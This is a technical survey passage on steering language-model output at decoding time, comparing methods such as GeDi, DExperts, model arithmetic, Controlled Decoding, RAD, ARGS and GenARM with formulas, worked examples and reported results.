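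Using a scorer the size of a small language model seems to help. Krause and colleagues compared their method, GeDi, with a small recurrent classifier run on every candidate token. An automatic judge found the requested sentiment in 73% of the texts generated with the classifier, compared with 96% for GeDi, and the classifier's texts had higher perplexity. However, GeDi's scorer started from a pretrained GPT-2, so the test doesn't show whether the benefit comes from the generative approach or from a better network.

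### Training the scorer to classify as well as to write

Ordinary language-model training rewards the scorer for predicting words, whereas steering depends on how well it separates the classes. The 2020 preprint therefore combined two losses:

L = m · L_g + (1 − m) · L_d

The generative loss L_g is the average of −ln P(xᵢ | x₁…xᵢ₋₁, label) over the tokens of the training texts. The discriminative loss L_d is the average of −ln P(label | x), with the class probability of each complete text computed by the length-normalised Bayes formula. The weight m sets the balance between them, and m = 1 is ordinary training. (The preprint calls this weight λ, but it has nothing to do with control strength.)

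Krause and colleagues found that the mixed loss improved the scorer's classification but made it worse at predicting words. The effect of the loss on steering depended on the task. For news topics, 74% of texts matched the requested topic with m = 0.8 and 61% with m = 1, as measured by an automatic judge. In an earlier run of the book experiment, ordinary training gave slightly stronger sentiment in both directions. But 16% of its negative passages resembled film reviews, compared with 7% for m = 0.6, so comparing classes does not always completely remove the influence of the training domain.

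The mixed loss also caused some texts steered by a toxicity scorer to stop mid-sentence. Krause and colleagues suspected that the scorer could assign a high probability to harmlessness only once a text had ended, which led decoding to favor the end marker. They fixed this by adding a constant that raised the prior probability of harmless text. In the published version, they dropped the mixed loss and trained with L_g alone.

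The GeDi paper also extended the method to topics that the scorer had not trained on. Each control code becomes "true" or "false" followed by the name of a topic, and the scorer learns whether the topic fits the text. At generation time, the user can insert any topic word. With sports left out of the training topics, GeDi still produced sports text in 62% of cases, compared with 6% for unsteered GPT-2 XL. For world news, the rate rose only from 22% to 30%, presumably because the pretrained model had learned a weaker link between the vaguer word "world" and its topic.

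### DExperts: adding and subtracting logits

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, skip the class probability. They fine-tune one small language model on text with the attribute, the expert, and another on text with the opposite attribute, the anti-expert. At each step, the decoder combines their logits z⁺ and z⁻ with the base model's logits z:

new logits = z + λ(z⁺ − z⁻)

Since logits are log-probabilities plus a constant that the softmax cancels, the formula is equivalent to

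new probability of xᵢ ∝ P(xᵢ | x₁…xᵢ₋₁) · [P⁺(xᵢ | x₁…xᵢ₋₁) / P⁻(xᵢ | x₁…xᵢ₋₁)]^λ

If the expert gives "superb" a probability of 0.06 and the anti-expert gives it 0.02, the decoder triples the word's unscaled probability at λ = 1. If both models give a word the same probability, its unscaled probability doesn't change, so DExperts benefits from the same cancellation as GeDi.

For sentiment, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the two models on fewer than 5,000 film reviews each. The base model was GPT-2 Large, with 774 million parameters, and λ was 3.2. They collected prompts by cutting sentences from web pages in half, and sorted them by how many of the base model's 25 continuations were positive. Neutral prompts had 12 or 13 and negative prompts had none, so steering their continuations towards positive text is a hard test for the negative prompts. The table shows the percentage of continuations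 that an automatic classifier judged positive, and the perplexity under GPT-2 XL.

| Method, steered positive | Neutral prompts | Negative prompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DExperts, large experts | 94.5 | 36.4 | 45.8 |
| DExperts, small experts | 94.6 | 31.6 | 42.1 |
| GeDi | 86.0 | 26.8 | 58.4 |
| Expert writing alone | 79.8 | 43.8 | 64.3 |
| GPT-2 further trained on positive web text | 77.2 | 14.2 | 30.5 |
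| DExperts, anti-expert only | 60.7 | 4.4 | 46.0 |
| PPLM | 52.7 | 8.7 | 142.1 |
| Unsteered GPT-2 | 50.0 | 0.0 | 29.3 |

On neutral prompts, experts with 124 million parameters did as well as experts the size of the base model. On negative prompts, even the best version of DExperts failed to produce a positive continuation in nearly two-thirds of cases. The expert alone did better there, but mostly by changing the subject to films, and its perplexity was the highest in the table apart from PPLM's. DExperts was more successful in the other direction, with 64% of its continuations of positive prompts turning negative. Liu and colleagues suggest that it is easier to turn a positive prompt negative than the reverse.

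DExperts also tests a version without an expert, using the base model in its place. The logits become (1 + λ)z − λz⁻, so this version requires examples only of the unwanted text. On negative prompts, the success rate fell to 4.4%. Some of the drop may come from weaker control, since this version used λ = 2, but there are two better reasons to expect it. First, making negative words less likely doesn't make positive ones likely, because the base model has plenty of neutral words to use instead. Second, the anti-expert was trained on film reviews and the base model on web text, so subtracting one from the other penalises the vocabulary of film reviews along with negative sentiment.

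### How the two formulas differ

GeDi and DExperts can start from identical distributions P⁺ and P⁻ and still steer differently. GeDi scores the whole prefix, including the candidate, while DExperts uses only the ratio for the candidate. Let r be the ratio P⁺/P⁻ for a candidate and o the odds that the text has the attribute before that candidate is added. Without length normalisation, GeDi's control likelihood is ro/(1 + ro). For a neutral word, with r = 1, it is o/(1 + o). At λ = 1, GeDi therefore multiplies the candidate's probability, relative to that of a neutral word, by

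r(1 + o) / (1 + ro)

The corresponding factor in DExperts is r. The table compares a word three times as likely under the wanted class with one three times as likely under the unwanted class.

| Odds before the word | GeDi, r = 3 | DExperts, r = 3 | GeDi, r = 1/3 | DExperts, r = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.94 | 3 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 1.007 | 3 | 0.98 | 0.33 |

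GeDi steers almost as strongly as DExperts while the text probably lacks the attribute, but hardly at all once the text clearly has it. This follows from Bayes' rule. If a review is already 99% certain to be positive, conditioning on its being positive changes very little. In effect, GeDi multiplies by the probability of the attribute, which cannot exceed 1, while DExperts multiplies by its odds. Because odds have no upper limit, DExperts keeps making the text more strongly positive.

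Which behaviour is better depends on the purpose and on how far one trusts the scorer. With exact scores and λ = 1, GeDi's unnormalised formula samples from P(x|c), while DExperts shifts probability too far towards the wanted class. But if the scorer overestimates the probability that the text already belongs to the wanted class, GeDi stops correcting too early, though it still penalises extreme words. At odds of 100 to 1 in favour of the wanted class, a word 1,000 times as likely under the unwanted class keeps about 9% of its relative probability with GeDi, compared with 0.1% with DExperts.

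Liu and colleagues conclude from their experiments that combining the models' probabilities directly steers better than using them to estimate a class probability. Their results favour DExperts as a complete system but do not isolate the effect of the formula. The two systems used different control strengths and different rules for discarding tokens, and GeDi also used length normalisation and a repetition penalty. Their scorers were trained on different film reviews too, although retraining GeDi's scorer on the DExperts reviews made it slightly worse. The weakening of GeDi's steering cannot easily explain its lower score on negative prompts either, because the unnormalised odds are low there and the two formulas nearly agree. Human judges also preferred DExperts for turning negative prompts positive. For turning positive prompts negative, they rated the two systems close on sentiment but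 GeDi well behind on fluency and relevance.

### What the scorers need

GeDi trains one model with two codes on labelled examples of both classes, while DExperts trains two models on separate sets of texts, unless the user accepts the weaker version with only an anti-expert. In the toxicity experiments, DExperts matched GeDi with only about 650 toxic comments. Both methods need only next-token probabilities, so they could also steer versions of GPT-3 through OpenAI's public interface. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, a 2026 paper on another way of altering logits, still uses both as baselines and identifies their main drawback as having to run separately trained models at every step.

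Like FUDGE's classifiers, both scorers need the same tokenizer as the base model. The decoder adds the scorer's score for token number 5,000 to the base model's score for token number 5,000, which is meaningless if that number stands for different strings in the two vocabularies. A scorer based on GPT-2 therefore cannot directly steer a model from another family. *Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) works around this by converting the scorer's most probable tokens back into text and re-encoding them with the base model's tokenizer. The match is only approximate, since a word that is one token in the scorer's vocabulary may be several in the base model's. Many systems avoid the problem instead. *DLLG* (2026), which combines specialised models token by token, assumes that they all come from the same family.

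### Model arithmetic

DExperts adds one model's logits and subtracts another's, and the same arithmetic works with other pairs of models. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) presents contrastive decoding as the DExperts formula without an expert, subtracting the logits of a weak "amateur" model from those of a stronger one. Proxy-tuning subtracts the logits of an untuned small model from those of its fine-tuned version.

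Dekoninck, Fischer and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic*, provide a general framework for such combinations. Given distributions Q₁ to Qₙ with weights λ₁ to λₙ, they look for the next-token distribution P that minimises the weighted sum of the KL divergences from P to each Qⱼ. A positive weight draws P towards a model and a negative one drives it away. The solution is

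P = softmax[(λ₁ ln Q₁ + … + λₙ ln Qₙ) / (λ₁ + … + λₙ)]

If M is the base model, M⁺ the expert and M⁻ the anti-expert, DExperts can be written as M + λM⁺ − λM⁻, and its weights sum to 1. A classifier C adds λ ln C to the numerator but nothing to the sum of the weights, so M + λC is the standard weighted-decoding formula used by FUDGE. Instead of separately trained models, a formula can use a single model with different prompts, such as one that asks for formal language and one that does not.

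Dividing by the sum of the weights makes some weights larger than written. For example, the weights in M − 0.6M_toxic, where M_toxic is the base model with a prompt that invites toxic text, sum to 0.4. Dividing by 0.4 gives 2.5 ln M − 1.5 ln M_toxic, which is DExperts without an expert at λ = 1.5.

Subtracting a whole model also changes the probabilities of words unrelated to the attribute. Dekoninck and colleagues address this with a union operator, which takes the higher of two models' probabilities for each token. The formula M − λ union(M, M_toxic) penalizes only tokens that the toxic prompt makes more likely, while the rest keep their original probabilities relative to one another. At λ = 0.96, the weights sum to 0.04, which makes the penalty so severe that in practice it works almost like a filter. A token that is just 10% more likely under the toxic prompt keeps about a tenth of its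 relative probability.

They tested the formulas on replies to 2,000 toxic messages from a 4chan forum. These are the results for Llama-2-13b. Perspective API, a public toxicity classifier, scored toxicity from 0 to 1, and perplexity was measured under the base model.

| Formula | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| M (no steering) | 0.288 | 13.5 |
| M + C (FUDGE) | 0.234 | 14.7 |
| M − 0.6M_toxic | 0.208 | 12.7 |
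| M − 0.96 union(M, M_toxic) | 0.201 | 11.1 |
| M − 0.96 union(M, M_toxic) + 0.04C | 0.172 | 11.4 |

For this model, the union alone improves little on plain subtraction. In a comparison of replies from the two, GPT-4 preferred the union in 40% of cases and subtraction in 38%. Adding the classifier gives a clearer gain. Dividing its weight of 0.04 by the sum gives 1, which is the full strength of Bayes' rule.

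In a second experiment, Dekoninck and colleagues combined several prompted models and a classifier in one formula and varied one weight at a time over 1,000 writing tasks. Most attributes, including simplicity and formality, increased roughly in proportion to their share of the total weight. Sport, however, barely appeared until its relative weight passed 1, and then rose above the level that a prompt alone produced.

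## Steering by a reward instead of an attribute probability

The scorers described so far learn from examples of a class, such as toxic and harmless comments. Some goals do not divide texts so neatly. A summary can be more or less good, and people often find it easier to say which of two summaries they prefer than to label one of them. A reward model turns such comparisons into a number r(x) for each text, and weighted decoding can use that number by putting an exponential in place of the control likelihood:

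target(x) ∝ P(x) · exp(λ · r(x))

The exponential turns differences in reward into ratios of probability. At λ = 1, one extra point of reward multiplies a text's weight by e, or about 2.7. As with logits, adding the same constant to every reward leaves the distribution unchanged. If r(x) = ln P(c|x), the factor exp(λ · r(x)) equals P(c|x)^λ, so the earlier weighting by control likelihood is a special case.

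A reward model's training determines what a one-point difference in reward means. Most reward models are trained with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer text x to text x′ is 1/(1 + exp(r(x′) − r(x))). If x scores one point higher than x′, this probability is 73%, and if it scores two points higher, the probability is 88%.

### The distribution that reinforcement learning aims at

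Developers of chatbots commonly use the same kind of reward to fine-tune the model itself, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that maximising the reward alone would ruin a language model. The ideal solution would be to write only the single text with the highest reward, and even a perfect reward model would not prevent this. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model. If Q is the distribution of the fine-tuned model, they maximise

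J(Q) = E_Q[r(x)] − (1/λ) · KL(Q‖P)

Here E_Q is the average over texts drawn from Q, and KL(Q‖P) is the KL divergence of Q from the base model. Many papers write the penalty's weight as β, which is 1/λ here.

A few lines of algebra give the best possible Q. Multiplying by λ does not move the maximum, and writing out the KL divergence as an average gives

λJ(Q) = E_Q[λ · r(x) + ln P(x) − ln Q(x)]

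Let Z be the sum of P(x)exp(λ · r(x)) over all texts, and let Q\*(x) = P(x)exp(λ · r(x))/Z. The first two terms in the brackets then equal ln Z + ln Q\*(x), so

λJ(Q) = ln Z − KL(Q‖Q\*)

Z does not depend on Q, so J is greatest when the KL divergence is zero, which happens at Q = Q\*, the weighted-decoding target. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives much the same proof and notes that the result was already known from earlier work that treats control as an inference problem.

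Korbak and colleagues interpret the result as Bayes' rule. If no reward is above zero, exp(r(x)) lies between 0 and 1 and can serve as a probability. For example, if r(x) is the log probability that a text x is inoffensive, then at λ = 1, Q\* is the base model's distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive. More generally, the base model is the prior and the reward is the evidence. Fine-tuning searches for weights whose distribution approximates the posterior, while weighted decoding tries to sample from it.

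Steering by a reward can fail in two ways. The reward may misrepresent what people want, in which case reaching the target exactly does not help, or the method may miss the target. Fine-tuning and weighted decoding share the first problem but differ in the second.

Fine-tuned models may not closely match Q\* in practice. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cautions that an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training at a chosen KL divergence. Korbak and colleagues concede that their account does not explain why average reward grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence during such training.

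Even the exact target, Q\*, can favour the answer with the lower reward. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Aware Decoding*, derive this from the ratio of two texts' probabilities under Q\*, which is their ratio under the base model multiplied by exp(λ · difference in reward). Suppose the base model writes one answer 100 times as often as another whose reward is two points higher. At λ = 1, the reward multiplies the better answer's relative probability by only 7.4, so the worse answer is still 13.5 times as likely. Berdoz and colleagues regard this as an inherited bias. On the Bayesian reading, it is the effect of a strong prior, and a user who wants to give the reward more weight can raise λ.

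### What score the next token should get

Q\* is a distribution over whole texts, and a decoder needs one over tokens. Adding up Q\* over all the texts that begin with the same tokens gives

Q\*(xᵢ | x₁…xᵢ₋₁) ∝ P(xᵢ | x₁…xᵢ₋₁) · E[exp(λ · r(x)) | x₁…xᵢ]

The average is over the ways in which the base model might finish the text. Rashid and colleagues write the rule as a ratio of two sums over continuations, which is as impractical to compute as the exact control likelihood. To compare it with practical methods, it helps to define the exact score of a prefix as

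S(x₁…xᵢ) = (1/λ) · ln E[exp(λ · r(x)) | x₁…xᵢ]

so that the decoder multiplies each candidate's probability by exp(λS). With r(x) = ln P(c|x) and λ = 1, exp(S) is the control likelihood of the prefix, and the formula reduces to Bayes' rule.

Several methods replace S with the value function, V(x₁…xᵢ) = E[r(x) | x₁…xᵢ], which is the average reward. S equals V when every continuation earns the same reward and is higher otherwise. Suppose one prefix always leads to a reward of 2, and another leads to 0 or 4 with equal probability. Both have a value of 2, so a decoder that uses V scores them equally. At λ = 1, the exact score is 2 for the first prefix and ln[(e⁰ + e⁴)/2], or 3.33, for the second. The exact target therefore gives the second prefix e^1.33, or about 3.8, times as much weight as the first.

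The exact score is higher because steering continues after this token. After the second prefix, the steered model takes the branch with reward 4 about 98% of the time, for an average reward of 3.93. Subtracting the 0.60 nats of KL divergence that this shift adds gives the exact score of 3.33. The value function instead gives the average reward when the base model finishes the text without steering. The gap narrows under weak control. At λ = 0.1, the exact target favors the second prefix by only 2%.

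### Controlled Decoding

Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, start from an objective for a single step. The next-token distribution should maximise λ times the expected gain in V, minus the KL divergence from the base model at that step. The proof above, applied to one token, gives the solution:

P(xᵢ | x₁…xᵢ₋₁) · exp(λ · V(x₁…xᵢ)), rescaled to sum to one

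They acknowledge that this objective is more restrictive than the whole-text objective of reinforcement learning. The difference matters even for a simple attribute if the reward is a log-probability, as it was in their experiments on helpful and harmless dialogue. Suppose the base model can finish a prefix in two equally likely ways, with control likelihoods of 0.9 and 0.1. Bayes' rule uses their average, 0.5. Averaging the logarithms and then exponentiating gives 0.3, so the method scores prefixes with uncertain outcomes lower than Bayes' rule does.

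Mudgal and colleagues offer two ways to train a network to predict V. In CD-FUDGE, the base model writes complete responses, the reward model scores them, and the network learns to predict the final score from every prefix, with squared error as the loss. This loss is smallest when the prediction for a prefix equals the average final score of its continuations, which is V. CD-FUDGE labels every prefix with the result for the full text, as FUDGE does, but the label is a number instead of a yes or no. CD-FUDGE requires texts from the base model itself.

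The other method, CD-Q, uses the Bellman equation, a standard identity in reinforcement learning. The value of an unfinished text must equal the average value of the texts one token longer, weighted by the base model's probabilities. Suppose the reward is the probability that a review is positive, and the network currently gives the four continuations of "The film was" from the first worked example values of 0.1, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. The training target for "The film was" is then 0.365. Only finished texts get their targets from the reward model, but over many updates the effect of those rewards spreads back to earlier prefixes. CD-Q can learn from texts that the base model did not write, but training requires the base model's next-token probabilities.

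At generation time, the decoder can use the network to reweight every token or to choose between blocks of text. In the blockwise version, the base model writes K candidate continuations of M tokens each, and the decoder keeps the one with the highest V before repeating the process. K controls the strength of steering, as λ does when reweighting tokens. Choosing the best of K blocks gives a KL divergence from the base model of at most ln K − (K − 1)/K nats per block, which is 0.96 nats for K = 6. Blockwise selection does not sample from either KL-regularised target, but it needs no reweighting of tokens, and a user sees the first words after one block instead of waiting for K complete answers.

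The experiments used PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model, as both the base model and the starting point for the scorer. In the first test, the reward was the length of the reply, which made it easy to check whether steering had worked. Blockwise CD-Q with K = 6 reached about the same length, at about the same KL divergence, as choosing the best of 50 complete replies. Blockwise CD-FUDGE did worse. Its length predictions were much noisier, perhaps because each training target came from a single sampled reply.

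For helpfulness and harmlessness, token-by-token control improved the replies little, while the blockwise versions of both methods improved them substantially. Neither blockwise version matched choosing the best of K complete replies, and among block sizes up to 32 tokens, shorter blocks generally gave a worse trade-off. Weak scoring may partly explain these results. On pairs of complete replies, CD-FUDGE identified the human-preferred reply 62.9% of the time and CD-Q 63.1%, compared with 70.9% for the reward model used to train them. Differences between single tokens are presumably even harder to score, whereas two 32-token blocks can differ considerably.

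A value function is specific to one base model because it averages the reward over that model's continuations. Rashid and colleagues consider this a drawback, since a new base model would require new training. Mudgal and colleagues tested their blockwise CD-Q scorer on two other PaLM 2 models without retraining it, and it still performed about as well as choosing the best of K complete replies. The models all came from one family, so the result may not extend to a base model that writes very differently.

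Weighted decoding can also combine separate scorers. Steering for helpfulness alone made the replies longer, so Mudgal and colleagues added a length scorer with a negative weight. This kept the length steady but lost some of the gain in helpfulness.

### RAD and its weighted loss

RAD, short for Reward-Augmented Decoding, applies the exponential formula to attributes with graded labels. Deng and Raffel fine-tuned GPT-2 Small on two million online comments, each with a toxicity label between 0 and 1. For a comment with l tokens and label r, the loss is

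[1 · (ρ₁ − r)² + 2 · (ρ₂ − r)² + … + l · (ρₗ − r)²] / (1 + 2 + … + l)

where ρₜ is the prediction after t tokens. In a 20-token comment, the prediction after the last token carries 9.5% of the loss and the one after the first token 0.5%. The network thus learns to score every prefix, but errors count for less where it has read little. The division by the total has a side effect: the same five opening words carry about 90 times as much weight in a 10-token comment as in a 100-token one, so predictions for early prefixes lean towards the labels of short comments.

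During generation, RAD takes the k most probable tokens, multiplies each one's probability by exp(λρ) and rescales. Deng and Raffel write β for λ. Because ρ stays between 0 and 1, no candidate can gain more than a factor of e^λ over another. FUDGE instead multiplies by the attribute probability itself. Two candidates with scores of 0.01 and 0.10 differ by a factor of 10 under FUDGE, but only by 2.5 under RAD at λ = 10. For scores of 0.5 and 0.9, the factor is 1.8 under FUDGE and 55 under RAD. RAD therefore favors good candidates over middling ones more strongly than FUDGE does, but distinguishes less between bad ones.

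In 2023, Deng and Raffel found that RAD gave GPT-2 Large a better balance of low toxicity and fluency than earlier weighted-decoding methods, and about the same balance as methods that retrain the model. RAD's scorer learned from human-written text, unlike Controlled Decoding's scorer.

### CriticControl

*Critic-Guided Decoding for Controlled Text Generation* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2022) takes its scorer from actor-critic reinforcement learning, in which one network (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) predicts the reward that will follow. The paper's system, CriticControl, freezes the actor, GPT-2, and trains only the critic. GPT-2 completes a prompt, a separate model assigns a reward based on how well the result fits the attribute, and the critic adjusts its predictions where they differ from later predictions or the final reward.

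The decoder multiplies a candidate's probability by V(x₁…xᵢ)/V(x₁…xᵢ₋₁), the critic's prediction with the candidate divided by its prediction without it. Since the reward is the probability of the attribute, this is Bayes' rule at λ = 1, including the denominator that most methods drop. In the "The film was" example, the probability of "superb" would be multiplied by 0.9/0.365, or about 2.5, and that of "boring" by 0.27. The denominator is useful because it keeps the ten most probable tokens, the only ones CriticControl adjusts, on the same scale as the rest of the vocabulary.

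In the topic experiments, Kim and colleagues sampled from GPT-2 at a temperature of 2 to expose the critic to varied texts. The critic therefore learned what follows a prefix when the model writes more randomly than usual, which is not quite the average in the formula.

The judge for topics was a general model that can rate a text's relevance to any topic. When people compared continuations of the same prompt, they found CriticControl's more on topic than FUDGE's in 53% of cases and less on topic in 32%, and more fluent in 46% and less fluent in 34%. On topics absent from the critic's training, such as food and music, 73% of CriticControl's texts were on topic, compared with 89% for the seven training topics. The paper reports lower perplexity than FUDGE (17 against 69), but much of that gap may come from how tokens were chosen, because CriticControl chose them greedily with a repetition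 penalty and the FUDGE figures came from the earlier paper.

### ARGS and reward models that learned from complete answers

The methods above all train a scorer for unfinished text. *ARGS* (2024), short for Alignment as Reward-Guided Search, instead uses an ordinary reward model trained on complete answers, so it can use any existing reward model. The decoder takes the k most probable tokens, appends each one to the prefix, runs the reward model on the result and adds λ times the reward to the token's logit. The greedy version then picks the token with the highest total. ARGS remains a common baseline. For example, *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) uses it with 25 candidates and a λ of 0.5 or 1.

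The objection is the theorem of Rashid and colleagues described earlier: a reward model that ranks all complete answers correctly may still give unfinished ones any score at all. Their own method, PARGS, keeps the decoding rule and changes the training. It cuts the preferred and the rejected answer at the same length and trains the reward model on the resulting pairs of prefixes, which inherit their labels as in FUDGE. (Rashid and colleagues sometimes group RAD with ARGS, but RAD also trains on prefixes, so the theorem does not apply to it in the same way.)

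The comparison of the methods covers summaries of Reddit posts, dialogue, and UltraFeedback, a set of varied instructions. The table shows each method's average reward over 100 prompts, according to a separate reward model that scores complete answers.

| Method | Summaries (GPT-2 Large) | Dialogue (Llama 2, 7B) | UltraFeedback (Zephyr, 7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | −0.11 | −1.42 | −0.18 |
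| Controlled Decoding (CD-FUDGE) | 0.32 | −1.08 | −0.04 |
| ARGS | 1.57 | −0.97 | 0.01 |
| PARGS, greedy | 2.06 | −0.97 | 0.21 |
| PARGS, sampled | 2.36 | −0.88 | 0.21 |
| Best of 10 complete answers | 2.20 | 0.17 | 1.15 |

Training on prefixes clearly helped with summaries, where GPT-4 also preferred PARGS to ARGS in 73% of comparisons. In dialogue, the gap between the two is smaller than the standard error of about 0.2. ARGS also improved greatly on the base model in the first column, which would be unlikely if its scores for prefixes were arbitrary. Real reward models trained on complete answers evidently carry some of what they learn over to prefixes.

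Rashid and colleagues prove that PARGS does not sample from Q\* either. The product of its step probabilities equals the whole-text target only if exp(λ · score) for each prefix equals the average of exp(λ · score) over its next tokens. The exact score S has this property, but a score learned from pairs of prefixes generally does not. They accept this mismatch to keep the running time reasonable, while others use sequential Monte Carlo to approximate the whole-text target more closely.

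### GenARM: a reward for every token

Another way to take the complete answer into account would be to finish it for every candidate token and score the results. Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024) tested a method of this kind, Transfer-Q, in *GenARM*. Transfer-Q, which tries ten candidates and extends each by 20 tokens, took 131 seconds to write 128 tokens, compared with 7 seconds for their own method.

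GenARM builds the reward model so that its score is a sum over tokens. The reward model is itself a language model R, and the reward of a text is its log-probability:

r(x) = ln R(x₁) + ln R(x₂ | x₁) + … + ln R(xₙ | x₁…xₙ₋₁)

Training uses the usual preference pairs and pushes this sum higher for the preferred answer than for the rejected one. In a model trained for harmlessness, words such as "respect" and "kind" received high rewards and "cruel" a low one, although the training data rated only complete answers. The decoder then samples from

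P(xᵢ | x₁…xᵢ₋₁) · R(xᵢ | x₁…xᵢ₋₁)^λ, rescaled to sum to one

and a single pass through R scores the whole vocabulary.

Xu and colleagues prove that any reward r can be written as a log-probability plus a constant. One can define R(x) as exp(r(x)) divided by the sum of exp(r) over all texts. The logarithm of R then differs from r only by a constant, which leaves Q\* unchanged.

The theorem applies to whole texts, but GenARM rescales the probabilities after every token. Suppose the first word can be A or B, and both P and R give each a probability of 0.5. After A, both models give each of two endings a probability of 0.5. After B, P gives the endings 0.9 and 0.1, while R gives them 0.1 and 0.9. At λ = 1, the products of the two models' probabilities for the endings sum to 0.5 after A and 0.18 after B, so the whole-text target begins with A in 74% of cases. GenARM begins with A half the time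 because its probabilities for the first word don't depend on how closely the two models match on the endings.

In practice, GenARM still did better than the alternatives that Xu and colleagues tried. They used a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to answer 300 prompts with each method, and GPT-4 rated GenARM's answer better than ARGS's in 65% of cases and worse in 26%. The result against Transfer-Q was almost the same, and GenARM was about level with a fine-tuned version of the model. On another set of instructions, ARGS often produced gibberish as its answers grew longer, which fits the objection to scoring prefixes with a model trained on complete answers.

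The decoder can combine several reward models, such as one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, by multiplying in each with its own exponent. When asked how to post a tweet that looks as if the president wrote it, a model fine-tuned for helpfulness explained how, while one fine-tuned for harmlessness only discouraged the idea. GenARM with equal weights advised against it and suggested a parody account. Later, *PARM* (2025) and *UniARM* (2026) each trained a single reward model to cover several preferences, so the decoder needs fewer models.

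Researchers have also applied this approach to models that answer questions about images. Chen and colleagues trained their reward model without human labels. They had the base model describe several altered versions of an image and merge the descriptions, then treated the merged answer as better than the model's original answer. The reward model has 1.5 billion parameters and took 0.4 hours to train. They report that it raised a 7-billion-parameter model's scores by 8.6% on a general test and 6.7% on a test for objects not in the picture.

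### Taking the reward from a fine-tuned model

Solving the Q\* formula for the reward gives r(x) = (1/λ) · ln[Q\*(x)/P(x)] plus a constant, so a fine-tuned model and its original together define a reward. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common fine-tuning method, therefore trains a model on preference pairs by treating that log-ratio as the reward.

Berdoz and colleagues use the ratio again during generation. At each step, their method discards tokens whose probability under the DPO model is below a set fraction of the top token's. It then picks the remaining token whose probability DPO has raised by the largest factor. In DExperts' terms, the fine-tuned model is the expert, the original is the anti-expert, and λ is infinite. The filter is essential because a tiny change in a very improbable token's probability can produce a huge ratio.

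The method deliberately abandons the balance in Q\* between reward and prior. In tests with four models and six preference datasets, it had the highest average reward in all 24 combinations. On UltraFeedback, one Llama model scored 2.21 with the new method. It scored 1.04 with emulated fine-tuning, an earlier method based on the same kind of ratio, and 0.68 when it chose the DPO model's most probable tokens. The margin over emulated fine-tuning was sometimes small, with a win rate of 52% in one combination. A reward model also did the scoring, so human readers might not agree with these results. Berdoz and colleagues also use the resulting answers as training data where human preferences are scarce, so that the model can improve without needing the second model when it generates text.

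## Computing and sampling the reweighted distribution, and what it costs

Every method that reweights tokens generates text with essentially the same loop:

```
repeat
    z ← the base model's logits for the prefix
    C ← a set of candidate tokens, chosen from z
    for each token v in C
        s ← ln P(c | prefix + v)          (the scorer)
        z[v] ← z[v] + λ · s
    for each token v outside C
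        z[v] ← −∞
    p ← softmax(z)
    draw a token from p and append it to the prefix
until the token is the end marker
```

Reward-based methods use the reward in place of s, and DExperts uses the difference between its two models' logits. The software adds logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities because very small products can round to zero.

The step that sets the other logits to −∞ is easy to overlook. The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so scoring a token can never raise its weight. If unscored tokens kept their original logits, a candidate with a control likelihood of 0.1 would drop to a tenth of its weight, while thousands of unscored tokens kept their full weight.

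### Which tokens to consider

Scoring the whole vocabulary is often too slow, and it can also lead the decoder to pick tokens that make no sense. A language model spreads a little of its probability over tens of thousands of unsuitable tokens, and a scorer's estimates for them are unreliable because its training texts contain few such continuations. Suppose that the base model and DExperts' expert both give an unsuitable token a probability of one in a million, and the anti-expert gives it one in a hundred million. These probabilities are all so small that the hundredfold ratio between expert and anti-expert may be noise. At λ = 3.2, the value used for sentiment, DExperts would still multiply the token's weight by 100^3.2, or about 2.5 million. If the other tokens kept their weights, the decoder would pick this token about 70% of the time.

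Liu and colleagues avoid this by truncating before they reweight. They keep only the base model's nucleus or its top k tokens, so no other token can be sampled. They then apply the expert and anti-expert and sample from the result without truncating again.

Truncating the candidates before scoring limits steering to words the base model already favours. In the example "The film was", a nucleus with p = 0.9 drops "superb". With p = 0.5, "boring" would be the only candidate, so no control strength could change the outcome.

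FUDGE's limit of 200 candidates is looser. Yang and Klein use it to reduce computation, and in the poetry and topic tasks they also sample only from the ten highest-scoring tokens after reweighting, to preserve fluency. A token that the base model ranks 150th can still be sampled if its control likelihood is high enough.

RAD samples directly from its k candidates, so k affects both computation and fluency. Deng and Raffel compared k = 20 with k = 50 on GPT-2 Large. With λ = 50, the larger set only slightly reduced the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation out of 25, from 1.4% to 1.1%, while perplexity rose from 13.1 to 17.6. In continuing negative prompts positively, the larger set raised the success rate from 51% to 62%, and perplexity rose from 21.8 to 34.0. The likely reason is that the 20 most probable words nearly always include a harmless one, but positive words are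 further down the list after a negative prompt.

GeDi adds a filter based on the class probability instead of the base model's probability. Krause and colleagues first reweight the vocabulary, then rank the tokens by class probability and keep the smallest group at the top of that ranking whose reweighted probabilities add up to at least ρ. They also keep every token whose class probability exceeds a threshold τ, because these tokens are already safely in the wanted class. Liu and colleagues ran GeDi with ρ = 0.2 and τ = 0.8.

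In the worked example at λ = 1, the filter with these settings starts with "superb", which has the highest class probability. "Superb" has only 0.123 of the reweighted probability, so the filter adds "funny", which brings the total to 0.452. It then discards "boring" and "long", although "long" was the most probable word after reweighting. After rescaling, "funny" has a probability of 0.73 and "superb" 0.27. The filter strengthens control, but it discards words that fit the context well but are neutral in sentiment.

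### When no candidate has the attribute

A candidate set may contain no suitable token. Under a yes-or-no constraint, every product is then zero, so the program cannot rescale them into probabilities. It has to consider more candidates or go back and change an earlier token.

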